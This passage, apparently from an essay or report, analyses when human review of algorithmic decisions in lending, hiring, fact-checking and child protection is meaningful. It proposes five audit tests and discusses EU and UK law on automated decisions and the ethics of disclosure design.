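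*Final authority* means that the person can change the outcome before it takes effect without being penalised for it. An auditor can check how many of the person's overrides stand and whether, after equally bad outcomes, the organisation treats people who overrode the software more harshly than people who followed it. The number of overrides is a poor test, because someone free to disagree may have no reason to.

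*Responsiveness* means that the reviewer's decision depends on her own information. To test it, an auditor keeps the software's message fixed and varies the reviewer's information. Among applicants with the same message, the reviewer should approve more of those who interview well. If there are no suitable records, researchers can give reviewers test files with the same message but different interview notes.

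*Gain* means that decisions are better with her than with the algorithm alone. For yes-or-no decisions where both mistakes are equally bad,

her accuracy − the algorithm's accuracy = *D*(1 − 2*r*),

where *D* is the share of cases in which they disagree and *r* is the share of those disagreements in which the algorithm is right. She therefore adds accuracy only if she is right in more than half of her overrides.

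A person's accuracy should be compared with that of the best algorithm available, which may not be the one advising her. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, people with the complementary algorithm were right 82% of the time, 10 points more often than if they had always followed it. But the predictive algorithm alone would have been right 76% of the time, so the real gain was 6 points. An employer that compared its staff only with the algorithm advising them could make them look more useful by giving them worse advice.

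*Effort* means she checks a case when a check could change her decision. Time spent and records opened are rough measures. A better test is to plant a few cases in which the software is wrong and the file shows why, then count how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

*Knowledge of the disclosure rule* means that the human in the loop knows what each message stands for and what the software leaves out. An auditor can test this by asking her how many of 100 applicants marked "approve" repay their loans and comparing her answer with the records. The organisation can also explain the rule in full to a randomly chosen half of its staff. If their decisions change, the design depended on a misunderstanding.

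A person can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has full authority and knows the prosecutor's rule, but she decides no better than if she had acquitted every defendant. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used their own information and overrode the algorithm freely, but they made more mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone.

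### Loan officers, fact-checkers and the caseworker

The table applies the tests to the best design for each of three groups from earlier sections. The caseworker is from the example based on Xu's model.

| | Loan specialists, cut at 50 | Fact-checkers, clear cases automated | Caseworker, blurred prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Every application | Uncertain statements only | 853 of 1,000 reports |
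| Responsiveness | Partial, and their impressions added nothing to the score | Yes | Yes, in every report she decides |
| Gain over the algorithm alone | No (74% correct against 82%) | Yes (74.9% against 73.3%) | Yes (a loss of 0.089 against 0.110) |
| Effort | Unclear, but they decided faster | Some, since they did better than chance at a score of 0.5 | The model assumes it |
| Knowledge of the rule | They knew the cutoff | They knew the scores were calibrated | The model assumes it |

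The loan specialists' results show how a design can raise accuracy by making people follow the machine more closely. Their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones by 12 in every 100 decisions when they saw the exact score, but by only 8 with the cutoff at 50. A bank that chose its display for accuracy alone would prefer one that stopped them overriding altogether. The specialists would still have formal authority over the decisions, but their judgment of an applicant would have no effect on them.

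The fact-checkers who handled uncertain statements contributed something. But the design improved overall accuracy by taking away from people the statements on which they did worse than the AI, more than half of the total.

The caseworker's information affects more decisions when she gives up authority over some of them. If she sees the full prediction and decides all 1,000 reports, nothing she hears from a caller changes her decision on the 750 with low scores, so her own information matters only in the other 250. With the blurred prediction, the agency decides 147 reports without her, but her information determines the outcome of the remaining 853.

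### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override the output or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

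The article names only automation bias. But Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists relied too little on the AI, and a warning about over-reliance might have made their decisions worse. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital that gives doctors two minutes for each scan may cause more over-reliance than the company that wrote the software.

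These rules require that somebody be able to intervene in high-risk cases. Xu's reading, that a person must decide every such case, is stricter than the text. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, is the only use for which people must confirm each result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so they do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

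Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A lender might try to avoid the article by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends.

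In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union had found that banks refused almost all applicants whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision, which is prohibited unless an exception applies. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. They would also struggle to find out how the score worked, because the bank generally would not know and the agency would not have to tell them.

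Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary, notes that the ruling depends on this factual finding about how banks behave. The Court's test resembles the test of responsiveness, but it cannot distinguish rubber-stamping from reasonable agreement. For example, the loan officer in the first section follows her software every time because she has no better information. Under Bayesian persuasion, a well-designed message is also likely to play a determining role, because a designer facing a rational person with no information of her own loses nothing by using only recommendations she always obeys.

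The UK has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions using sensitive data, such as health records. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft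 automated decision making guidance* (2026).

The same Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on automation if the process includes an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The human must have some authority over the decision, but the Act doesn't require evidence that anyone uses it.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a more demanding standard for other organisations. A reviewer should assess each decision while she can still change it, and she should have the authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the data behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some people's cases unreviewed, and helping to design the system does not count. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory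 Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to consider, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, shows how this standard applies to coarse messages. Most employers the ICO engaged with thought their software only supported decisions. In one case study, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The employer is in effect using selective automation without admitting it, and must either have somebody properly consider every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

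According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO proposed that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree with it most of the time.

These rules cover reviewers' authority, understanding and, in the UK, effort. None requires human review to make decisions more accurate, so an organisation could comply fully even if its reviewers were as careful and as often wrong as the worst of the bail judges.

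Ben Green (2022) made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem safe, and they shift responsibility for its failures to the staff who use it. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review. The five tests could supply some of that evidence, but they cannot settle whether the agency should use the algorithm.

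### The argument for disclosure design

Someone who is more hopeful than Green could reply that human oversight often fails because organisations give people the wrong information. On this view, careful disclosure design can keep them meaningfully involved. The argument has five premises:

1. People add something that the algorithm lacks.
2. Some disclosure rule lets their contribution count.
3. The designer can find that rule.
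4. The designer's goal is one that the person or the public accepts.
5. Withholding information is compatible with the person's authority.

### Do people add something?

The best-known evidence against the first premise is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

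These averages cover both good and bad displays, so they do not show what a well-chosen one could achieve. People have done better in newer experiments that deliberately tested designs. McLaughlin and Spiess's participants and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers both outperformed the algorithm alone, although McLaughlin and Spiess had made sure that their participants knew something the algorithm did not.

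The larger worry is that this advantage will not last. The predicted gain from including people in fact-checking is only 0.3 percentage points with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.4 points with the older GPT-4o. Software can increasingly search the same sources as people. A caseworker who visits a family will still notice things that no database contains, but once she writes them down, the software may be able to use them too. An organisation should therefore repeat the test of gain whenever its software or data changes.

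Some reasons to involve people do not depend on accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can answer for the decision. Giving her that chance may be worth some loss of accuracy, but a bank that keeps its reviewers for this reason should not claim that they catch the software's mistakes.

### Can their contribution count?

Useful knowledge does not guarantee that a useful display exists. Suppose the law made the child protection agency leave every report to its caseworker. As before, she investigates only if the chance of danger is at least 0.6, her own signal is right 80% of the time, and the software's scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Let *b* be the chance of danger that a message implies. If *b* is between 0.273 and 0.8, she follows her own signal and is wrong a fifth of the time, so the agency's expected loss is

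0.2 × [0.6*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*)] = 0.08 + 0.04*b*.

If *b* is between 0.2 and 0.273, she never investigates, and the loss is 0.6*b*, which is higher than the formula gives. Since *b* must average 0.35 across all reports, no display can bring the average loss below 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.35, or 0.094. Her average loss is also 0.094 with no software, so under the best display her knowledge would affect decisions but the algorithm's would add no value.

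The agency has two ways around this limit. It can decide some reports itself, which reduces the loss to 0.089 but leaves nobody to review those cases. Or it can address the reason she investigates too rarely, which is that she finds investigations burdensome. If the agency hired enough staff to bring her threshold down to its own, it could show her every score and reduce the loss to 0.086. Disclosure design can compensate for a conflict of aims, but removing the conflict may be better.

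### Can the designer find the rule?

The designer needs to know how people respond to each message, and a small error can make the outcome much worse. For example, the caseworker's blurred prediction fails badly if her true threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.6.

Showing that a person adds anything also takes a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer overrides the software in 20% of cases and raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, the same gain as in the fact-checking experiment. An auditor would need about 6,000 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that gain from luck. For a gain of five points, about 600 would be enough. Few reviewers handle 6,000 cases before the software changes, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

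A designer can combine data from many reviewers and does not need to find the perfect rule. Agarwal and colleagues measured people's accuracy at each score and predicted the results of five new designs to within two percentage points. An organisation could test displays the same way before adopting one, and choose a display that still works if its estimates are somewhat wrong. Such testing is easiest for tasks like fact-checking, where somebody can establish the right answer, and much harder in bail or child protection, where the decision affects what anyone can observe afterwards.

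### Whose goal does the design serve?

Everything that helps a well-meaning designer also helps a vendor that earns a fee on every loan. Even an honest designer may have a questionable goal. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the workers seem to have been looking for the children an investigation would help. A design that made them follow the foster-care prediction more closely might have improved measured accuracy but served children worse.

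One safeguard is to publish the goal along with the disclosure rule. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. An outsider with only that information cannot check whom a scoring system serves. For public agencies, Green's proposal for democratic review would go further by letting people reject the goal as well as learn about it.

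Staff and the public may still want different things. A caseworker's dislike of paperwork is not a good reason to leave a child in danger, so an agency can fairly design the system to counteract it. But her belief that an investigation would harm a particular family may show that the agency's goal is wrong. The agency can't tell from her decisions alone which of these explains an override, so it should ask for her reasons before treating the override as an error.

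### Is it acceptable to withhold information?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Cass Sunstein instead considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The loan specialists knew the cutoff, so little about the message was hidden. But the message worked because it avoided a mistake in their reasoning without correcting it, so it might still be manipulative under Sunstein's definition.

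Thaler and Sunstein propose in *Nudge* (2008) that a government should use only influences it would be willing to defend in public. By this standard, a bank should tell its officers that it hides exact scores because people who see them tend to trust their own impressions too much. Bovens warns in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that such techniques typically work best "in the dark", but some still work when disclosed. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete hypothetical instructions for end-of-life care, and the preselected option influenced their choices even after the researchers had told them about it. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test whether their cutoff would still help officers who knew why the bank had chosen it. More of their specialists preferred the full score than preferred a yes-or-no message, so a bank could not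 assume that its staff would agree with its choice.

The caseworker's situation is different because she reasons correctly. The agency can tell her the whole disclosure rule, including the share of high-scoring reports in the pool, and she will still find it best to act on her own signal. The agency hides only the scores of individual reports. Other professions accept similar limits, as when journal referees review papers without knowing who wrote them, and few people think this reduces the referees' authority.

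But unlike an author's name, which should not affect a referee's decision, a score of 0.8 is strong evidence that a child is in danger. The caseworker might reasonably object to deciding such cases without evidence that her employer has, because she would miss some of the children in danger. UK law may support her, since the ICO expects reviewers to consider the relevant data and factors behind a decision.

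The agency can reply that the blurred prediction protects more children overall. This may justify the policy, but it does not make the caseworker responsible for its results. If the agency withholds a score, it should answer for the mistakes that the score would have prevented. It could also let her see the score after she records a first decision, and then let her revise that decision. She would regain access to the evidence, but she might also go back to dropping cases that the agency wants her to investigate. The agency could test for this by giving the option to randomly chosen caseworkers and comparing their decisions with the others'.
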